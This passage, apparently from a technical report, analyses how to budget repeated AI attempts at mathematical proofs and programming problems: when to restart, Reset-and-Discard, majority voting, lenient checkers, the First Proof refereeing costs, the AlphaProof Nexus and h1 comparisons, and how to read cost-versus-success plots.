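Whether to restart depends on how the chance that the next dollar brings a solution, given that none has come yet, changes during an attempt. If that chance falls, restarting helps, as on problem A, where an attempt that starts with the right idea finishes quickly and one that doesn't is rarely worth continuing. If it rises, restarting hurts, as on problem B, where a proof needs a lot of groundwork that a restart throws away. If it stays constant, m(t)/F(t) is the same for every t and the cutoff makes no difference.

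The rule assumes enough money for as many attempts as it takes. With a fixed budget B, a cutoff of c pays for q full attempts and leaves r dollars for a shorter one at the end. The chance of success, as given in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), is then

1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r)).

With a $200 budget, one long attempt succeeds 60% of the time on either problem A or problem B. Twenty $10 attempts succeed 99.9% of the time on A but 18% on B, where four $50 attempts succeed 34% of the time. The same paper proves that no cutoff is right for every problem. For any cutoff below the budget, there is some F for which a single uninterrupted attempt does better. If the budget covers at least two attempts of the cutoff length, there is also an F for which repeated attempts stopped at the cutoff do better.

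### Choosing a cutoff without knowing F

Nobody knows F for an unsolved problem, and a bad guess can lead to the wrong restart strategy. According to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017), the wrong strategy can take much longer on average than never restarting.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also gave a schedule for this situation. The attempts have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., in any unit the user chooses. Most attempts are short, but the maximum length keeps doubling, and the attempts at each length used so far add up to about the same total. Whatever F is, the expected computation is within a logarithmic factor of that with the best cutoff.

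*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tests this schedule in simulations based on a language model's search for control policies. With a unit of five iterations, the schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff. With a unit of one, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because most of the budget went to one-iteration runs. The extra cost is small when runs are cheap, but it could reach thousands of dollars when each attempt costs hundreds.

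Records of earlier attempts can also help in choosing a cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's six attempts at Erdős problem 74 all succeeded, at costs from $47 to $271. If those six costs represent F, letting every attempt finish costs $159 per solve, while stopping each attempt at $84 would yield only two solves from the six attempts and cost $234 per solve. Letting attempts finish looks better here, though six attempts are a small sample. For the many conjectures that Astra never solved, there are no successes from which to estimate the best cutoff.

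### Whether to abandon an attempt midway

Money already spent on an attempt can't be recovered, so the choice is between continuing with the remaining budget and starting afresh with the same amount. If an attempt at problem B has cost $50 without success and $150 remains, continuing succeeds 56% of the time, while at least one of three fresh $50 attempts succeeds 27% of the time.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares continuing an attempt with restarting it for coding agents. Each attempt and its replacement shared a cap of 75,000 tokens. After 20,000 tokens, a learned predictor or a random rule stopped some attempts and started replacements with the remaining 55,000. Continuing solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average than any of the 56 restart rules tested. With SWE-agent, a coding agent, and the model Qwen3.5, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks, while the median restart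 rule based on the predictor solved 20.7%. Part of the reason is that replacements that needed between 55,000 and 75,000 tokens ran out before finishing. The cap was tight for this agent, which solved 47.3% of the tasks without one, so restarts might do better with a larger budget.

A half-finished attempt can also look more promising than it is. If it succeeds after another thousand tokens, the earlier work may have helped, or the problem may have required more tokens in total. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) distinguishes between these explanations by cutting an attempt off after t tokens, sampling several continuations of about a thousand tokens each, and comparing their success rate with that of fresh attempts given the same total number of tokens. The earlier work helped only if the continuations succeed more often.

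### Longer attempts with h1

The strongest evidence for longer attempts on open problems comes from h1, which attempted each of six Erdős problems sixteen times. On the five problems that h1 solved at least once, Moalla and colleagues found that a single attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $138. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping at the first proof cost at least $202 for the same success rate, whichever cap the team tried on each attempt.

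More attempts raised the solve rate but cost more. Without a lower cap, the average solve rate over the five problems was 95.7% with three attempts and 99.5% with six. The best balance between the number and length of attempts also varied by problem. On Erdős problem 152, ten attempts reached 87.5% for $483, which was better than the smaller numbers of attempts tested until the budget reached $535, when six longer attempts reached 94.2%.

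A long h1 attempt is a series of partial restarts, which may be why it keeps making progress. At regular intervals the harness discards the conversation but keeps the proof file and a summary of what worked and what failed. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap, h1 solved 50 of 100 competition problems when it reset the conversation after every turn, 72 when it reset after every ten turns and 60 when it reset after every 200. One successful attempt in the study went through 1,123 resets.

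A larger budget also helps only if the model keeps working. h1's detailed prompts include an instruction not to give up just because a problem is open. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt at each problem with these prompts solved more problems than six attempts at each with one-line prompts and the same cap per attempt.

Other agents have gained less from long runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models with increasing budgets in four domains. Their accuracy usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell. The harness made the agents use their whole budget, so some may have abandoned a correct answer. A proof checker prevents that, because the attempt ends when Lean accepts a proof, but it can't stop the gains from levelling off.

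### How the sixth problem changes the ranking

Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus when both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared cost given success, the only measure available for both systems.

| System | Solve rate, five problems | Cost given success, five problems | Solve rate, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic version, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |
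| AlphaProof Nexus, full version, one attempt | 76.0% | $317 | 71.7% |

On five problems, h1 has the highest solve rate and the lowest cost. When the sixth, Erdős problem 125, is included, the full version of AlphaProof Nexus has the highest solve rate, by three points. Costs cannot be compared across all six because they are averaged over successful attempts, and h1 never solved problem 125.

The solve rates are too close to rank the two systems confidently. The full version made ten attempts per problem, so its average solve rate has a standard error of up to about 7 points over five problems and 6.5 over six. The difference in cost is much larger, and is understated because the $317 leaves out the cost of running AlphaProof. These results don't show how the systems would compare on a typical open problem, since all six problems were among the nine that AlphaProof Nexus had already solved.

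With three attempts, h1 reaches 79.7% on all six problems, more than the full version reaches with one. But extra attempts can't help with problem 125 until someone fixes h1's interface to Lean.

### Short attempts in competitive programming

On programming contest problems, repetition beat persistence. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested three models on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all published after the models' release. They compared three ways to spend up to $2 on a problem:

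- repeated single calls to the model, each of which writes a complete solution without running any code
- one run of SWE-agent, which can write, run and debug code in a terminal
- three independent runs of SWE-agent, each with a third of the money.

The site's judge determined which solutions were correct. At every spending level, repeated calls solved more problems than either way of using the agent, with all three models and at all three difficulty levels. They also did better when each method was allowed 50 model calls, so the agent's more expensive calls don't explain the gap. When another model reviewed the failed agent runs, the most common weakness was an algorithm that was too slow (19.3%). In 7.4% of cases, the agent kept making small changes to the same wrong approach.

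Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for comparing methods. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C pays for C/c attempts, and they all fail with probability

(1 − p)^(C/c) = exp(−C × [−ln(1 − p)/c]).

The best method for a fixed budget is therefore the one with the largest −ln(1 − p)/c. For small p this gives the same ranking as c/p, the cost per solve, but the two can disagree when p is large. Suppose an attempt with method X costs $10 and succeeds 50% of the time, while an attempt with method Y costs $20 and succeeds 90% of the time. X has the lower cost per solve, at $20 against $22. But a $20 budget buys either two attempts with X, which solve the problem 75% of the time, or one with Y, which solves it 90% of the time. Cost per solve is the right measure for someone who will keep paying until the problem is solved, rather than stop at a fixed budget.

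By this rule, an expensive agent has to be very reliable to be worth using. If a single call succeeds 30% of the time and an agent run costs ten times as much, the agent must succeed at least 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97% of the time.

The rule also gives a best length for an agent's attempts. Let π_q be the agent's chance of success within q calls and ζ_q the cost of those calls. The cost-optimal cutoff is the q that maximizes −ln(1 − π_q)/ζ_q, and any money left should go to new attempts of that length. On one of the easier problems, the agent's cost grew almost as the square of the number of calls, because each call processed a longer conversation. The best cutoff there was finite, so the agent should have stopped and started again instead of spending its whole budget on one attempt.

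These results are consistent with those from h1 because the tasks differ. A contest solution is short enough to write in a single call, and the hard part is finding the right algorithm, as in problem A above. A long formal proof is more like problem B. The longest proof h1 produced had 7,124 lines, which no model is likely to write correctly in a single call. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent, and they accept that one designed for contests might do better.

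### When learning from mistakes beats starting afresh

One clear advantage of a longer attempt over a fresh one is that the model can see what has already failed. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when this helps. They treat a solution as a chain of n steps with at most W options at each, and the model tries repeatedly within one conversation. After each failure it reflects, marks one step as wrong, and becomes less likely to take that step again.

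Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two equally likely options at each, and only one path is correct. A model making independent tries would need about a million on average, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Now suppose the model reflects after each failed try, finds the first wrong step and never repeats it. Each mistake it finds rules out every solution that begins the same way, and there are only 20 ways to leave the correct path, so the model succeeds by its 21st try at the latest.

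Wolf and colleagues prove a more general version in which reflection is only sometimes right. The number of tries then grows roughly in proportion to n × W, while the number of independent tries can grow exponentially with n. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model has at least some small chance of taking a correct next step.
- Once the same early mistake has appeared in enough failed tries, reflection identifies it with at least a fixed probability.
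- Each time reflection marks a step as wrong, the model becomes less likely to take it.
- The model never resumes from a partial solution that it has already marked as wrong.

The advantage can disappear if reflection finds only late mistakes. In the 20-step example, if reflection marks errors only in the second half until that half has none left, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve for at least the first thousand tries. Praising a wrong step can also do harm, because it makes the model more likely to repeat that step.

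The experiments give these assumptions only partial support. A small Qwen model asked to find an error planted in a chain of arithmetic often picked the right step, but sometimes picked a later one. When small DeepSeek models corrected themselves on competition problems, most corrections barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Wolf and colleagues also found that models often return to rejected ideas, which they consider a major reason for failed searches. The theory also leaves out the dollar cost of rereading a growing conversation, because it counts only the number of tries.

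Telling a model only that its earlier answers were wrong may work no better than having it start afresh. Meir and colleagues gave two Llama models their previous wrong answers to school mathematics problems and asked them to try again. After three rounds, the models had solved about as many problems as with fresh attempts. Lean's error messages are more specific, but they show where a proof fails, which may be long after the choice that made it fail.

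Lean is more useful for preserving correct work. A continuing attempt can keep the lemmas that Lean has accepted, while a fresh attempt has to get every part right again. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* calculates that, in the worst case, a chain of 100 steps is 95% reliable only if fewer than about one in 2,000 accepted steps is wrong. Lean easily meets that standard for formal proofs. If each step passes half the time and accepted steps are kept, 100 steps take about 200 tries at individual steps, whereas an attempt that had to get all 100 right in a row would almost never succeed.

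### Many problems at once

With a whole list of problems to solve, there is a third option, which is to move on. Meir and colleagues call their method Reset-and-Discard:

1. Put the problems in a queue and make one attempt at the first.
2. If the attempt succeeds, remove the problem. If it fails, move the problem to the back of the queue.
3. Continue with the next problem until the money runs out or the queue is empty.

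The method works because each failure on a problem lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt at it will succeed, so the next attempt should go to a problem with the fewest failures so far. Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per round is at least as good as any larger number when nobody knows the problems' difficulties in advance.

They compare this with working on each problem until it is solved. With an endless supply of problems, half with p = 0.5 and half with p = 0.01, working to completion takes an average of 51 attempts per solve, because each hard problem takes 100. Making one attempt at each problem and then moving on takes 3.9 attempts per solve. If the spread of difficulty follows a power law with an exponent below 1, the average number of attempts per solve when working to completion also rises over time. With the exponent of 0.34 they measured for a small Llama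 model, solving twice as many problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts.

With a finite list, the queue eventually contains mostly hard problems and returns diminish as before, but the method can still save many attempts. Meir and colleagues reanalysed the 250 attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded for each of the 266 SWE-bench Lite bugs with stable tests. The table shows how many attempts are needed to fix a given share of these bugs.

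| Share of bugs fixed | Working each to completion | Reset-and-Discard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 35 |
| 15% | 9,576 | 293 | 33 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18 |

The savings in dollars were similar, by a factor of 18 to 38. With a total budget equal to one attempt per problem, a small Llama model solved 64% of 164 Python programming problems under Reset-and-Discard and 9% when it kept working on each problem until it was solved.

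However, few people would make thousands of attempts at one bug while hundreds of others waited, so a fairer comparison is with a rule that makes up to two attempts at a problem before moving on. On the same Python problems, with a budget of three attempts per problem, that rule solved 81.7% and Reset-and-Discard solved 84.5%. With a budget of five, the figures were 87.3% and 88.2%.

The order of attempts doesn't matter if there is enough money to give every problem its full number. Suppose each problem gets up to five attempts, stopping at the first success. Finishing each problem before starting the next then produces the same solves at the same expected cost as going through the list in five rounds. Rounds are better when the money might run out partway, because every problem gets a first attempt before any gets a second. They also show which problems are hard, so only those need to go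 to a more expensive model.

Reset-and-Discard treats every problem as equally valuable and every attempt as equally expensive. When values or costs differ, it makes more sense to compare the chance of success multiplied by the value of a solution, per dollar spent. If each attempt costs $100, a 1% chance of proving a theorem worth $50,000 has an expected value of $500, while a 17% chance of proving one worth $1,000 has an expected value of $170. The first is the better use of the money, even if many attempts at it have already failed.

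### When only one answer will do

Reset-and-Discard doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer, such as a mathematician trying to settle Erdős problem 125 or a safety evaluator who has to find out whether a model can break into a particular network. With one problem to work on, the method is the same as ordinary repetition, and the only choices left are how long each attempt should be and when to give up.

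When every problem on a list must be solved, their order doesn't change the expected total number of attempts. A problem with a success rate of p = 0.01 per attempt takes 100 attempts on average, whether it comes first or last. Starting with the easy problems does bring most of the solutions sooner.

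## When nothing reliably checks the answer

pass@k assumes that someone can tell which of the k attempts is correct, as Lean does in most of the examples so far. Without a checker, someone holding a hundred different answers still has to choose one, and the chance of returning a correct answer can be far lower than the chance that one is available.

*When More Sampling Hurts* measures both quantities. Its main data set has 256 answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The gap was smaller for better models on easier problems. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B produced a correct answer to every problem within 10,000 attempts, and its most common answer was correct for 87% of the problems. The 70B version's most common answer was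 correct for 97%.

### Majority voting

As attempts increase in majority voting, also called self-consistency, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. More attempts therefore help on problems where that answer is right and hurt where it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of attempts produce wrong answers that never repeat, and a random draw breaks any tie.

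| Attempts | Correct answer is among them | Vote returns the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 36% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |

Voting becomes slightly more accurate at first, because a few attempts are enough for the correct answer to outvote the scattered wrong ones. As more attempts are added, the popular wrong answer wins more often. If the probabilities of the correct answer and the popular wrong answer were swapped, a vote among 100 attempts would return the correct answer 89% of the time, even though most individual attempts would still be wrong.

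Voting can pick the correct answer without a majority, as long as no wrong answer is more common. In the Llama 3.2 1B data, the correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, although more than half of the attempts were correct on only 20%. Voting could therefore solve at most 45% of the problems, and it had roughly reached that limit after 64 attempts.

Voting among a handful of attempts can also go wrong because the answers are too scattered. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested small Qwen and Gemma models with five attempts per question. The five attempts gave 3.8 different answers on average for Qwen and 3.0 for Gemma, so two votes were often enough to win. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winner had no more than two votes. In 42% to 67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five but lost. Some of those losses were probably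 bad luck that more attempts would have corrected, but when a model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

Voting also works only when answers can be compared, as numbers can. Two correct proofs of the same theorem will rarely match, so a system that writes proofs needs some way to judge each one.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

One option is to train a second model to score the attempts, then return the one with the highest score. Brown and colleagues found that results from such reward models, like those from majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that systems using a learned checker to steer the search itself beat plain repeated sampling with few samples but fell behind it with many, because the checker sometimes ranked good lines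 of reasoning below bad ones.

Another option is to accept or reject each attempt separately and stop at the first acceptance. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, there are three possible outcomes:

- the attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability p
- the attempt is wrong but the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f
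- the attempt is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

A rejection just leads to another attempt with the same three probabilities, so it doesn't affect which kind of acceptance comes first. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f),

whatever the number of attempts. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, this is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%.

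| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |

A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 20 is too lenient in this example, because wrong attempts are 99 times as common as correct ones. For the accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, the checker could accept only about 1 wrong answer in 900. Harder problems need much stricter checkers. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 were correct, the checker could accept only about 1 wrong answer in 9,000.

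A strict checker creates a different problem if it rejects correct attempts. If it never accepted a wrong answer, these rejections would only mean making more attempts. But if the checker in the example rejected half of the correct attempts and still accepted 5% of the wrong ones, the chance that the first accepted answer is correct would fall from 17% to 9%.

Checking each attempt more than once helps if the checks make different mistakes. Two independent checks with f = 0.05 would both accept a wrong answer only 0.25% of the time, and an accepted answer would then be correct 80% of the time. In the first round of the olympiad system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the model writes 128 proofs and checks each distinct one up to 64 times, for a maximum of 8,192 checks per problem. A proof passes only if at least 60 of its checks return a readable score and all of those scores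 rate it correct. Because the same model writes and checks the proofs, all 64 checks could miss the same error.

Even strong models are unreliable judges of research proofs. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how serious the worst flaw was in each of a set of proofs from withdrawn conference papers. Reviewers had found errors in some of these proofs and described others as correct. For a pair with one proof of each kind, the model rated the flawed one worse with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

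### Why false solutions accumulate on hard problems

The formula gives the same accuracy for any number of attempts at one problem, but across a set of problems, accuracy falls as attempts continue. In the earlier set, where half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, 87% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct if f is again 0.05. By the eleventh attempt, nearly all the problems without an accepted answer are hard ones, so only 18% of newly accepted answers are correct.

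Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They took Python programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed hidden tests that included decimals.

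These false successes made up a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were actually correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that the tests accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. For the mixed set above, with the same penalty, the first two attempts at each problem are worth making, but the third is expected to lose more than it gains. On a problem known to be hard, with p = 0.01, even the first attempt is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a fifth of the value of a correct one.

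The best limit varies a lot, though. With smaller penalties, it was much higher for the Code Llama models, whose false successes increased only slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their experiments also covered only short programs with tests written by people.

### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

When a wrong answer would have serious consequences and no program can check the work, people have to read it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how much reading this took in the second round of First Proof, where four AI systems tried ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 proofs. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days in June 2026, and two or three of them read each proof without knowing which system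 had written it.

Generating the proofs cost $9,116 in total, or about $234 each. Grading them took about 60 expert-days, or 1.5 days per proof, not counting the organizers' time. The referees received modest research funding. At $500 per expert-day, the grading would cost $30,000, more than three times as much as the proofs.

The gap between the cost of checking a proof and the cost of generating it is greatest for the cheapest system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten proofs for $117, or about $12 each, and each took about as long to referee as a proof that cost hundreds of dollars. If a $12 attempt succeeded 10% of the time and checking were free, each solve would cost $120. With about $770 of expert reading per attempt, each solve would cost around $7,800, and making the attempts cheaper would save at most $120 of that.

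The way the systems write makes their proofs harder to check. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called grading such work "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

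Some verdicts were also borderline, so Howlett gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten. A proof passed if its errors were minor, which the organizers defined as so easy to fix that nobody would need to review the correction.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing proof. Like pass@k, this measures whether any of the attempts succeeded. A mathematician with all four proofs of a theorem and no referees would still have had to work out which one, if any, was correct.

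Adamczewski and Bloom point out that grading must be repeated for every new system. The October round again took thirty reviewers two days. First Proof also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered rather than submit a wrong proof. Some of the grading work can be reused, since *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second-round referee reports into a test for AI proof checkers.

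### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof mostly avoids this problem. In FrontierMath Erdős, a program called Comparator reruns each submitted proof in full through Lean's kernel and accepts it only if it proves the exact statement given, with no extra assumptions. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. With these checks, the false-acceptance rate f is close to zero, so further attempts cost money but rarely lead to a false proof being accepted.

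The remaining problem, described earlier, is that a formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, in the early 2000s. Moalla and colleagues report that h1 nevertheless found a short disproof of the version in the Formal Conjectures collection. The disproof was valid, but the formal version had left out a hypothesis. Such an omission can make a true theorem false. For example, without the requirement that the space be compact (roughly, finite in extent), ordinary three-dimensional space would be a counterexample.

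The faulty statement was easy to spot because Perelman had already proved the theorem that h1 appeared to disprove. A short disproof of an open conjecture is harder to interpret, because the conjecture itself might be false. Short disproofs by h1 also exposed several other faulty statements, most of which the collection's maintainers have since corrected.

A system that tries many formal statements will tend to solve the faulty ones, because the fault often makes them easy. If it tries 300 formal versions of open problems, nine of them faulty, and solves all nine and 3% of the rest, it will report about 18 solutions, half of them to the wrong problem. More attempts won't fix this, because every attempt uses the same faulty statement.

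Like problem 125, Erdős problem 741 uses the ambiguous word "density". AlphaProof Nexus disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. This affects how to count its results, since the nine Erdős problems it solved were formal statements drawn from seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

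The usual safeguard is for an expert to read the formal statement. Bloom did this for the 18 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős that an automatic system had translated into Lean. Checking a statement is much less work than refereeing a proof, and is needed only once per problem, however many attempts follow.

Some of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 needed their formal statements checked, and the rest needed refereeing. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. About 216 results had no complete Lean proof. Refereeing them at First Proof's rate of one and a half expert-days each would take more than 300 expert-days.

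## Reading a plot of cost against success

A plot of cost against success usually has dollars on the horizontal axis and the solve rate on the vertical axis, so the best corner is the top left. Some plots reverse the cost axis, which moves the best corner to the top right. Each point represents a choice of system, number of attempts and budget.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One option dominates another if it costs no more, solves at least as much, and is strictly better on one of the two. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are four invented systems on the same set of problems, with failures included in the cost:

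| System | Mean spend per problem | Solve rate | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $50 | 40% | $125 |
| Birch | $100 | 45% | $222 |
| Cedar | $120 | 40% | $300 |
| Elm | $200 | 80% | $250 |

Ash dominates Cedar because it solves as many problems for less money. Nothing dominates Ash, Birch or Elm, so those three form the frontier. In the software repairs that Brown and colleagues priced, five attempts with DeepSeek dominated one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

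Birch is on the frontier but is still a poor choice for anyone with many problems. Sending two-thirds of the problems to Ash and one-third to Elm also costs $100 per problem on average, and it solves 53% of them instead of Birch's 45%. Splitting problems at random between two options can reach any point on the straight line between them, because average cost and success rate both shift in proportion to the split. For any option below such a line, some split therefore solves more problems for the same money. With a single problem, choosing between Ash and Elm at random with the same two-to-one odds gives the same expected cost and chance of success, although only one of them will run.

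The line is straight only when the horizontal axis is mean spend. Cost given success is weighted toward the more successful system, because that system contributes more of the successes. If Ash's successes cost $50 each, Elm's cost $200, and Elm succeeds twice as often, an equal split has a cost given success of $150, not the $125 halfway between them.

### One system with several numbers of attempts

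Plots often join the results of one system at K = 1, 3, 6 and 10 attempts into a curve. Some of these four options may not be worth choosing, because another system or another point on the same curve dominates them. In the earlier example of parallel attempts with a few very expensive searches, a second attempt raised the solve rate from 90% to 99% and halved the mean spend, so two attempts dominated one.

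A frontier also covers only the options that someone tested. In the same example, nobody tested stopping an attempt after $1, a bargain that would have succeeded 80% of the time.

### Four versions of AlphaProof Nexus

The best-known plot of this kind for open problems comes from Tsoukalas and colleagues, who compared four versions of AlphaProof Nexus:

- the basic agent, whose subagents work alone with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean
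- the basic agent with AlphaProof, which its subagents can ask to fill gaps in a draft
- a version whose ten subagents share their drafts, while a cheaper model ranks the drafts to decide which ones to develop further
- the full agent, which has both AlphaProof and shared drafts.

The main figure has a panel for each of six Erdős problems, with cost given success on the horizontal axis. The first two versions appear as curves with points at K = 1, 3, 6 and 10, which the team simulated by grouping single attempts. The other two appear as single points because each of their attempts already uses ten subagents.

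The basic agent solved all nine problems that the full agent had solved. This surprised the team because simple agents had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the project. The full agent was 2 to 5 times cheaper than the two simpler versions on problems 138 and 125, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four problems in the figure. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference on four of the six problems but saved money on 12(ii) and 125.

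The supplementary material gives solve rates for all nine problems, each based on ten trials. A trial is a group of ten subagents for the two simpler versions and one attempt for the others.

| Problem | Basic | Basic with AlphaProof | Shared drafts | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
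| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The average solve rate is 88% for the basic agent and 80% for the full one, but no version is best on every problem. On problem 138, the full agent matches the basic agent's 100% at a lower cost, so it dominates ten basic subagents. On problem 26, the solve rates are also equal, but the basic agent is cheaper and dominates the full one.

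The team also tried the full agent with fewer subagents. With three or six, it was more efficient on the easier problems but no better on the hardest ones. With one, it did worse than the basic agent, apparently because shared drafts help only when several subagents add to them.

With either of two smaller models in place of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts of up to 24 hours each. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. Cost given success is undefined for these options, so they cannot appear on a plot that uses it as an axis, whatever they cost to run.

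### How much the AlphaProof Nexus plots can support

With only ten trials, luck can change the results a lot. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The figure has no error bars for the two versions that share drafts. On problem 125, the full agent succeeded in five trials and the basic agent in one. If they were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time. The evidence for a real difference is somewhat stronger than this 14% suggests, because the basic agent's hundred separate attempts contain more information than its ten groups. The clearest gap is on problem 152, where the basic agent succeeded eight times and the full agent once. A gap at least that large would occur about 0.5% of the time if the agents were equally good.

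Costs are uncertain too. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the cost of a proof varies widely for most problems and versions. Two of the comparisons also rely on costs from a single success, the full agent's only successful attempt on problem 152 and the basic agent's only successful group on problem 125 at K = 10.

Problem 125 also shows how cost given success can mislead as an axis. Only one group of ten attempts found a proof, so there was probably just one success in the hundred attempts. The plotted cost includes all ten attempts at K = 10, but only the successful one at K = 1. If all attempts accrue costs at about the same rate, the group had cost about ten times as much as the successful attempt alone by the time the proof appeared. So if the full agent is 2 to 5 times cheaper than ten basic subagents, it is 2 to 5 times more expensive than one. This measure therefore ranks a single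 basic subagent as the cheapest way to prove problem 125, even though it probably fails about 99 times out of 100.

Counting the failed trials removes the paradox. If a failed trial costs as much as a successful one, cost per solve equals cost given success divided by the solve rate. On problem 125, this multiplies the basic agent's cost at K = 10 by ten and the full agent's by two, so the full agent's advantage grows from 2–5 times to 10–25 times. On problem 152, the full agent's disadvantage grows from about 2 times to 16 times. These figures are rough, but the plots appear to understate the differences between the agents on both problems.

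The costs also leave out AlphaProof, which used about 27.5 hours of chip time per problem, or roughly $60. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that including it would not change the results beyond the margin of error. That is plausible where a proof costs hundreds of dollars. But on problem 741(ii), every version's mean cost was below $25, so including AlphaProof would more than triple it unless quick proofs used much less chip time than average.

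The choice of problems favors the full agent. The nine are those it had solved in an earlier run on 353 problems, so the list excludes any problem that only the basic agent could solve. The team made new attempts for the comparison, so the solve rates are fair for these nine problems but not for open problems in general. If the full agent really solves problems like 152 only a tenth of the time, then for each one on the list, about nine similar ones were left out, and the basic agent might have solved most of those. This selection makes the basic agent's success on all nine more impressive, but the figure doesn't show which agent would solve more of the 353.

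### How the axis bends the curve

According to the figure's caption, the curves for the two simpler versions show diminishing marginal returns at higher budgets, but the choice of axis alone could produce that shape.

Suppose each attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and someone keeps trying until the first success or the Kth failure.

| Attempts allowed (K) | Solve rate | Cost given success | Mean spend |
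|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | 48.8% | $1.85 | $2.44 |
| 10 | 89.3% | $3.80 | $4.46 |

The curve flattens when success is plotted against cost given success. Going from one attempt to three adds 34 percentage points per extra dollar, and going from three to ten adds 21. The curve is a straight line when success is plotted against mean spend, and both steps add exactly 20 points per dollar, as derived earlier.

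The difference comes from the money spent on failed searches. When K = 1, 80% of searches fail, and cost given success leaves out 80 cents of every dollar spent. When K = 10, it leaves out only 24 cents. Part of the apparent rise in cost is therefore money that was there all along and that the measure has only now started to count. The two measures are related by

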